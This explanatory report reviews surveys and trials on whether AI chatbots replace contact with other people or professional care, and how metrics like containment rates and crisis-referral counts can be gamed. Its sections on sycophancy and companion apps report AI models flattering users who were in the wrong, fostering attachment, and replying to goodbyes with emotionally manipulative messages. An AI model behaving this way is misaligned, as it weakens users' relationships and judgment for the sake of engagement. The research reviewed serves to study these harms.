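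KFF's comparisons by age are easy to misread because the percentages are shares of all adults in each age group, including those who never asked AI. KFF reports that 16% of adults under 30 used AI for mental health advice and didn't follow up with a professional, more than twice the share among those aged 50 and over. But 28% of adults under 30 had used AI this way, so about 57% of these young users didn't follow up, almost the same as the 58% among users of all ages. The share is higher among young adults mainly because more of them ask AI about mental health. By the same calculation, about 58% of young users didn't follow up on physical health advice, compared with 42% of all users, so young users do seem less likely to see a doctor after asking about physical health.

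The West Health-Gallup figure of 14% comes closer to measuring substitution, since it counts people who skipped visits because of the AI's advice. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary. Raynes and Maese project the 14% to 14 million adults, but that would require 100 million recent users. They also report that only 25% of US adults, or roughly 67 million people, have used AI for health information, and 14% of that is about 9 million at most. The survey may have counted recent users more broadly than the 25% suggests, so the 14% is safer to quote than the projection.

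PBS concludes from KFF's poll that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional for health information in the past year. That share is reassuring, but it includes anyone who consulted a professional even once. A person who went from four doctor's visits a year to one would still be among the eight in ten.

Neither survey reports how many people saw a doctor only because an AI answer persuaded them to. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and some of them probably went to a doctor as a result. If more than 14% did, AI may have led more people to seek care than to skip it.

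## Trials and surveys of users' contact with other people

A runner who gets a good answer about a swollen knee from ChatGPT may never mention the knee to a friend at the running club. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people about their social lives, usually before and after several weeks of using a chatbot or giving one up. Other researchers test what chatbots tell people who are lonely or attached to a chatbot.

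### What the questionnaires ask

| Outcome | Measure | What one question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of social network | Lubben Social Network Scale (six questions) | How many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale (eight-question version) | How often the person feels they lack companionship |
| Time with others | Short daily surveys | How long the person spent socialising |
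| Emotional dependence | "Craving" questions from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots | Whether being without the chatbot is distressing |
| Attachment | A weekly rating from 0 to 100 | How sad the person felt when the conversations ended |
| Willingness to repair a quarrel | A rating from 1 to 7 | How willing the person is to apologise or put things right |

These outcomes can change independently. Someone can feel lonely despite seeing people every day, or become attached to a chatbot and still see their friends as often as before. Only the measures in the first and third rows track contact itself. The Lubben scale mostly counts people rather than the time spent with them, so someone who starts seeing the same two friends half as often may get the same score.

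### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation. Some people got personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, some got impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. Across the nine resulting groups, 981 people completed the study.

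Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT reduces contact with other people. Average scores for loneliness and for social networks fell slightly over the month, but the researchers say that holidays or the season could have caused this.

The randomised comparisons show small effects on dependence and no clear effect of voice on people's social networks. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than people who used text, and people who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower. This adjustment could have biased the comparison, because the version people used affected how long they chatted (4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice). People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose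 their own topics.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with lower network scores, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to chat longer. For example, a participant whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have both talked to ChatGPT more and had fewer people to see.

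The correlation with social networks is also small. A person whose daily use was one standard deviation above average (higher than that of roughly five in six participants) scored about 0.05 points lower on the network scale, which runs from 0 to 5. This is equivalent to three people in ten each dropping one step on one of the scale's six questions, for example from two relatives to one. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

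Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, more than 60% didn't finish or broke the rules, for example by missing three days in a row. People who stopped because they preferred human company are therefore missing from the results.

### Which came first

Surveys over longer periods have the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. Use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person.

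The researchers consider this consistent with "social displacement", psychologists' term for such substitution. However, they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Someone who took up Character.AI because they had always had few friends would look the same in these data as someone who had neglected their friends for it. Both could be happening, since a lonely person may turn to a chatbot and then have less reason to go out.

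### Warmer chatbots

A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made five versions of Meta's model Llama 3.1 by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, showed an interest in the user and claimed to have had their own experiences, while the coldest were formal and distant.

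Warmer versions of the AI made users more attached to it. They rated their sadness when conversations ended about six points higher out of 100, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. But their social health, a score that combines answers to the loneliness and Lubben scales, differed from that of people with the colder versions by only 0.04 standard deviations. The margin of error rules out a difference much larger than 0.1 in either direction. A rise in attachment is therefore poor evidence that people are seeing less of each other, at least within a month.

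Kirk and colleagues also included a behavioral measure. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked to it once. Participants who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 out of 100, against 36), which suggests that the ratings reflected real feelings.

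This trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so even the comparison group used AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or, in the comparison group, played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But without adjusting for starting scores, a trial this size has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a smaller loss of contact.

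### Two weeks without AI

The most direct way to test whether an assistant replaces contact with other people is to take it away, as the browser extension did with Google's summaries. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a random half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the others to do so for one day. An extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

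The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Unlikely |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Unlikely |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Unlikely |
| Time spent socialising, averaged over the period | +0.13 | Possibly |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | Easily |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.10 would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The researchers conclude that people also spent more time socialising, but their evidence is mainly that the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

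When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, participants mentioned in 7.7% of the answers that they had asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. They reported little or no change in about 42% of the answers and described worse or mixed interactions in 9%.

Participants knew they had given up AI, so those who earned $80 for avoiding it for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could bias the comparison if the people who left differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

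The follow-up two weeks later gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports. The two-week group said they were now using AI much less than the others did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the change in use didn't clearly differ between the groups. Some may have cut back on other assistants, which the records wouldn't show, but some may have overestimated how much they had changed.

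Even so, this is stronger evidence of substitution than the correlations with heavy use. It is also compatible with the trials that found no effect on social health, because those trials asked people to have an extra conversation each day, often on a set topic. A five-minute chat about gratitude replaces very little, whereas someone who gives up ChatGPT altogether has to find another way to fix a spreadsheet or choose a present, and may ask a colleague or a sister.

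Zhao and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for more minutes a day benefited more from stopping. One might expect them to benefit more if time spent on AI replaced time with friends. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. Habits may take years to form, in which case a month is too short to see them. Measuring over only two weeks may also exaggerate the benefit of stopping, since people who suddenly lose a tool may ask friends for help at first and later go back to ordinary search engines.

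### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

An assistant can also affect how people handle their existing relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied "sycophantic" replies, which flatter users or take their side too readily. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

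The researchers then tested the effect on people in two experiments, randomly assigning each participant either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel and an AI reply to it, and answered as if they were the person who had asked the AI. In the second, 800 participants talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their own past.

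| Experiment | Fall in willingness to repair the quarrel (7-point scale) | As a share of the other group's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quarrel | 1.45 points | 28% |
| The person's own quarrel | 0.49 points | 10% |

The 10% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because those participants knew the other side of the story and had a relationship at stake. Both the 28% and the 10% come from participants' ratings of their own intentions, so they don't show how many fewer people apologised. The researchers didn't check what participants did afterwards. Cheng and colleagues published a later version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and a total of 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion.

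Both groups got a response from AI, so the results show that flattery does worse than franker advice but don't show whether AI does worse than no advice. In the invented quarrels, the franker reply agreed with the forum that the person was in the wrong. If that reply made readers more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, some of the 28% is a benefit of frankness rather than a harm of flattery.

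Other experiments suggest that the harm has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their first inclination, even though the AI was measurably sycophantic. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a conflict in a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than people who discussed one with a neutral AI.

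Ibrahim and colleagues did find a negative effect over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or to have no sessions. People with the sycophantic AI ended less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. Measuring only time spent with others would have missed both changes.

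### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

An assistant may also help people talk to each other. Someone who dreads raising unpaid rent with a flatmate could practise first, and someone who has lost touch with a brother could get help with the opening message. The assistant is available at any hour and won't tell the flatmate or the brother. With this help, a person who would otherwise have said nothing might start the conversation.

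*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found a small increase in how much active users felt drawn to other people. Many said that trying out their thoughts on an AI and acting on its suggestions had improved their relationships. People seem to act on such suggestions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

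But the reports of better relationships are the users' own impressions, and the active users also became more likely to turn to AI first for mental health support. Practising a conversation with an AI can also replace having it with the person concerned. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic AI were more likely than those who had used a neutral one to feel they had talked it through enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. To test the argument better, researchers could randomly offer people help with a conversation they had been putting off, then ask both them and the other person whether it took place.

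### Scoring what the chatbot says

Testing a chatbot's replies takes much less work than following its users for a month. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages of the kind an attached user might send and classified four models' replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

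*Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, lists four reinforcing behaviours: flattery or agreement, human-like language, isolating the user from others, and trying to keep the user talking. Only isolation directly concerns ties with other people. A model that writes "happy to hear from you" and then suggests phoning a friend could still score as reinforcing companionship, so the scores don't mean the models usually discouraged people from seeing their friends. A study of contact should report isolation separately.

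The original benchmark used one AI model as a judge, while *Beyond Small Talk* takes the majority verdict of three. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because there were only three possible ratings (low, medium and high) and a majority needed only two judges to match. Three similar models can also make the same mistake.

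In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post from October 2025, OpenAI defined emotional reliance as a concerning pattern of use, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

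Small errors can greatly distort an estimate of something so rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the 0.15% of users it flagged would be false alarms. The system would also miss people who have withdrawn from their friends but never mention it to ChatGPT.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 97% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. For example, when a user says they prefer talking to AI, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to reply that it is meant to add to what other people offer, not replace them. OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so neither percentage describes everyday use. The following month, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, starting with GPT-5.1.

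Replies that encourage contact with other people may not lead to more of it. Fang and colleagues used an AI model to classify ChatGPT's messages in their month-long trial. The text version reminded users of the value of human connection in 23% of its messages on average and suggested social activities in 15%, more than either voice version did. Yet people who used text didn't end the month with larger social networks than people who used voice, and they were slightly more dependent on the chatbot.

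### Companions that won't say goodbye

Some companion apps press people to stay. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had GPT play the user on six of these apps. After four exchanges, GPT sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. More than a third of the 1,200 replies were emotionally manipulative. Some of these hinted at a reward for staying or implied that leaving would hurt the character. Others demanded an answer to a question or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

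That audit shows what the apps do but not whether it keeps people talking, because GPT played the user. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people got either a manipulative reply or a neutral one when they tried to leave. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Because people who get a polite farewell usually send little or nothing more, even a 14-fold increase may amount to a few extra messages. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did, so a longer session doesn't mean that the user enjoyed it.

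These experiments provide good evidence that an app can delay people's departure, because they record what people did rather than what they remember doing. The delay's effect on human contact depends on where the person was going. Five more minutes of talking to the app might make someone late for dinner with a friend, or might only delay their going to bed.

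## What happens to the measures when companies are judged by them

If a regulator or newspaper ranks assistants by how often they send people elsewhere, each company has a reason to raise its figure, and the easiest way to do that may not help users reach a source or a person. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities try to use it for control. The law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A click on a link normally suggests that the reader wanted more than the answer gave, but if the company held back part of the answer to get the click, the reader may only have wanted the missing part.

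### Raising each figure without helping anyone

In the invented example of 1,000 answers, the assistant put five links in each of 600 answers, and people clicked 75 times on those 3,000 links. The company could add five links to each of the other 400 answers, including those that only corrected someone's spelling. The share of answers with a source would rise from 60% to 100% without any more clicks. This would show up in the click-through rate, which would fall from 2.5% to 1.5% (75 clicks on 5,000 links).

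If regulators judged the company by visits instead, it could leave its answers incomplete. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg might get two sentences on why timing matters and a link to the cooking time. If 140 more answers led to a visit this way, referral incidence would rise from 6% to 20%. To detect this, an auditor could have the assistant give full answers to a random half of its users. If those users finish sooner than the others and are just as satisfied, the extra clicks sent traffic to websites without helping readers.

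A company can raise its click-through rate by showing fewer links. Suppose 200 of the answers produced 50 of the 75 clicks. If the assistant kept links only in those 200, the rate would double to 5% (50 clicks on 1,000 links), but total clicks would fall by a third. The company could also report a higher figure without changing the product, by dividing the 60 answers that led to a visit by the 600 with links instead of by all 1,000, which turns 6% into 10%.

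The table adds some measures that come up below.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it | Second measure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that display a source | Add links nobody needs | Clicks per link displayed |
| Referral incidence | Cut answers short | Satisfaction and time taken, compared with full answers |
| Click-through rate | Show links only where people tend to click | Total clicks, and visits per 1,000 answers of every kind |
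| Clicks on cited links | Link to the company's own pages | Visits to websites the company doesn't own |
| Number of crisis referrals | Attach a helpline number to every reply | Needless referrals, as a share of people who needed none |
| Containment rate | Make it hard to reach a human | Repeat contacts about the same problem |
| Share of AI answers that cite a website | Count a site as cited if it ever appears | Average share per check, and visits from those answers |
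| Session length, if shorter counts as better | Split one long session into several | Total minutes per person per week |

A company can manipulate the second measure in a pair too. Pairing still helps because the easiest way to improve one measure usually worsens the other, so improving both takes more effort and is more likely to involve a better product.

### When giving up counts as success

Companies have long judged their customer-service bots by containment rate, the share of contacts that the bot closes without a human. They want the bot to send fewer people to employees, whose time costs money. *What is containment rate*, a guide from the software vendor Kaizo, gives the example of 1,000 conversations, 650 of which never reach a human, for a rate of 65%. Most companies that calculate the rate don't check whether the bot solved the problem, so a customer who gave up counts the same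 as one who got help.

Suppose the bot solved the problem in 400 of those 650 conversations and the other 250 customers gave up. If the company hides the button for reaching a person and 100 more customers give up, containment rises to 75%, though the bot still solves only 400 problems. Counting customers who call or email days later about the same problem would reveal some of the failures, but it would miss anyone who never tries again. Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, another vendor's guide, lists these repeat contacts as a common source of disagreement over the rate.

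The same hang-up can also count as either a failure or a success. According to Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, bot vendors often record an abandoned conversation as a failure when the client pays only for successful outcomes. The client could still count that conversation as a success in its containment rate. Ada, which sells customer-service bots, reports that it and several other companies are moving away from containment rate.

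A government phone line shows that definitions matter even when the numbers are accurate. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers about 94 million calls to the agency's national number in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million, employees handled 33 million, callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million got a busy signal. The agency counted both automated and employee-handled calls as served, so it reported serving 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before.

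Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. That adds about 31 million calls over the year, but the total served rose by only about 27 million, so employees seem to have served about 4 million fewer callers. This is a rough estimate, because the two years' figures come from different phone systems and the agency counted some automated calls more than once until April 2025.

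The agency doesn't count every hang-up as a success. Between May and September, it separately recorded 3.8 million callers who left the automated system without giving a response or completing a task. But someone who heard one automated answer, found it useless and hung up would apparently count as served. The post-call survey can't measure how often this happens, because it goes only to people who spoke to an employee. Of the callers who answered the survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact.

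The waiting times have a similar problem. In September 2025, the official average wait was 7 minutes, but that average included a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback. Callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who took a callback waited just over an hour. If callbacks made up the same share of calls that month as over the whole year (72% of the calls employees handled), counting everyone's full wait would give an average of about 50 minutes. That would exaggerate the inconvenience, since people can do other things while they wait for a callback, but counting zero minutes understates it.

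### Choosing which calls to count

The IRS, the US tax agency, reported that it answered 87% of calls during the 2025 filing season. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* explains that this figure covers only certain phone lines and excludes calls routed to compliance departments or automated systems. Employees answered 32% of all calls. That isn't the true success rate either, because a call that an automated system handled well still lowers the percentage.

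Results also depend on which months are counted. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that the level of service on the main phone lines ranged from 92% in January 2024 to 48% in June. It recommended that the IRS widely publish full-year results, because the better-known figures covered only the filing season.

A second measure is useful only if someone collects it properly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, asks the agency in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* to measure whether its bots resolve people's issues. The IRS replies that its bot surveys already ask whether the bot helped. The Advocate counters that measuring satisfaction alone doesn't show why some conversations fail. Records of live chats with employees had a more basic flaw in that they listed more outcomes than chats. FedScoop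 reported that the IRS had logged 635,684 resolution codes for 613,056 chats in 2023 and 2024.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online.

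The count can rise for very different reasons. The table describes an invented app that sends one notice a year to each person in crisis and each person flagged by mistake.

| What changed | Users | Users in crisis | Crises detected | False alarms | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Looser triggers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
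| More users | 150,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| More distress | 100,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

The public would see the number of notices rise from 600 to 900 in every case. If detection improves, the app reaches 300 more people who need help. If the triggers are loosened, it only produces 300 more false alarms. If distress increases, the app helps more people but also misses 800 who need help, up from 500. The count would also reach 900 if the app sent some people the same notice twice, because the law requires a count of notices rather than people.

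We can't resolve this from the report, because the law limits the report to the number of notices and a description of two kinds of protocol. The description might mention a looser trigger, but the report won't include the number of users or missed crises. The law does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which may discourage the crudest triggers.

An analysis from the California Legislature describes what looks like an earlier version of the bill that went further. That version would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular independent audits. The number of detections alone would still mix real crises with false alarms, but auditors could have separated them by reading a sample of conversations, including some that triggered no notice.

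It's unclear whether operators will want a high number or a low one, because people could take a high number as a sign of either a vigilant company or a dangerous product. But anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a missed referral seems more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a needless one, so operators have a reason to send too many notices. As with advice to see a doctor, researchers would need separate rates for missed and needless referrals to tell whether this had happened.

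### Websites that want to be cited

Websites have also begun to treat citations in AI answers as a target. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation. According to Abu-Fadel, the news site Axios tests questions that users are likely to ask and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Its head of newsroom AI operations says that the company focuses on authority and that its short, structured articles suit AI models. Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers can reduce a publisher's chance of being cited. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, suggests that publishers could protect their premium journalism and leave their free articles open.

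There is little agreement on what works. Abu-Fadel cites a Reuters Institute report that found no standard method, and Eeman says he has seen "countless playbooks" with contradictory advice. Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube have each been the most-cited site at different times, so a method that worked in spring might fail by autumn. Eeman thinks small outlets may have an advantage when they publish information that few others have, such as local news.

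Chance can easily make a useless change look effective. Suppose an AI answer always has a 25% chance of citing a certain page, and the page's owner checks 12 times a week. The page will be cited at most twice in about 39% of weeks and at least four times in about 35%. If the owner rewrites the page after a bad week and sees it cited four times the next, the rewrite may have done nothing. A better test would be to rewrite a random half of a site's pages and run the same queries several times before and after. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells citation measurements, state that they make no claim about whether such efforts succeed.

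Pew found that people rarely open cited sources, so even a method that reliably earned citations might not bring visits. Citations can still be worth money in negotiations. Eeman imagines a publisher telling an AI company, "We are in 80% of answers." The AI company should ask how the publisher counted, because in one set of AI Overviews the share of sites that counted as cited ranged from 19% to 72% depending on the rule used.

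### What OpenAI says it optimises

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said its goal wasn't to hold people's attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

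These aims are compatible, but neither requires ChatGPT to send people anywhere else. Someone who used to ask a sister for recipes and a colleague for help with spreadsheets might now open ChatGPT six times a day for two minutes each time. Their sessions would be short, their problems solved and their return rate high, but they would talk to their sister and colleague less. To detect this, OpenAI would have to measure contact with other people as well as return visits.

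OpenAI made a firmer statement in January, when it announced advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" among its principles, promises to put user trust before revenue, and says that ads don't influence answers. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that people want AI to give them time back or improve their time together, not become "a layer separating people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He gave no figures on whether ChatGPT does what they want.

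Advertising gives OpenAI a financial reason to want more conversations. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that its advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, where most requests are unrelated to work, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's answers if its maker had tuned it to earn advertising revenue. This incentive is a reason to check OpenAI's claims, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

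Ads also complicate counting referrals. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can choose to pay per valid click, so OpenAI has to count these outward clicks. If it included them in a published referral rate, the rate could rise just because OpenAI sold more ads. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.*, reports ad click-through rates from Similarweb's panel. Ad clicks should be kept separate from clicks on the sources behind an answer, as they were in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

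Purchases and bookings inside the chat have the opposite effect. OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that ChatGPT's agent could book a doctor's appointment, and it introduced purchases within ChatGPT that September. A runner who has the agent book a physiotherapist reaches an expert without clicking a link. A company whose product did this often would look worse on referral incidence even as it sent more people to professionals, so completed bookings need a separate count.

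### Whether outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes data about how people use ChatGPT in a series called Signals. According to the guide OpenAI issued with the first version, every figure in that version was either a share of messages or a ranking of places by use, and none covered clicks, referrals or session length. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers topics, work use, regions and age groups. These data can show that people ask for advice more often than before, but not whether they then called anyone. The series has a different purpose, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes as helping researchers and policymakers understand AI's effects on the economy.

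Advertisers get more information about what people do later. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes tools that connect ads with later purchases, and says OpenAI is exploring work with partners on experiments that compare geographic areas. For example, a shop might advertise in some cities and not in others, then compare sales to estimate how many purchases the ads caused. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a change to ChatGPT's answers leads more people to see a doctor.

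Even session lengths wouldn't fully test a claim about what a company optimises. Average time could rise because people bring harder problems, or fall because the model got faster. The results a company uses to decide whether to release a new version would be better evidence. If OpenAI repeatedly rejected versions that increased daily use but helped fewer people finish their tasks, its claim about what it optimises would be credible.

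Privacy is the main reason for companies not to publish such figures, because a record of someone asking about a lump and then opening a cancer charity's website reveals sensitive health information. Google gives the same reason for not showing site owners individual queries. Rivals could also learn which features work, and spammers might use detailed click data to manipulate results.

The reply to the privacy objection is that outsiders need only rates, not individual records. OpenAI already uses software to classify messages without anyone reading them, and it adds random noise to the totals, a method called differential privacy. How strongly this protects users depends on a number called epsilon, which Rijo reports was 1 for the latest months. With epsilon at 1, adding or removing one message can make any published result at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for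 exceptions.

A referral rate could still be accurate enough to use with that kind of noise. If 5,400 of 100,000 sampled sessions led to a visit, an error of 100 sessions either way would only change the rate from 5.4% to 5.3% or 5.5%. Noise is a bigger problem for small groups, such as people in one town who asked about HIV, and OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer requests. Rivals and spammers would also learn much less from aggregate rates published a few months late than from the click data for individual sites.

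Goodhart's law is a harder objection. If a referral rate is published, journalists may rank companies by it, and companies may then cut answers short to climb the ranking. Publishing the paired measures would help, but a company could still learn to game both. Companies would find it harder to prepare for an outside auditor who picks a new sample of conversations each year and doesn't announce the checks in advance.

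Managers can also end voluntary publication whenever they want. In March 2025, the Social Security Administration added 13 phone measures to its website. A month later it had dropped ten of them, though it had added other charts. In July it removed nearly all the measures and charts, but it kept the number of calls handled by automation.
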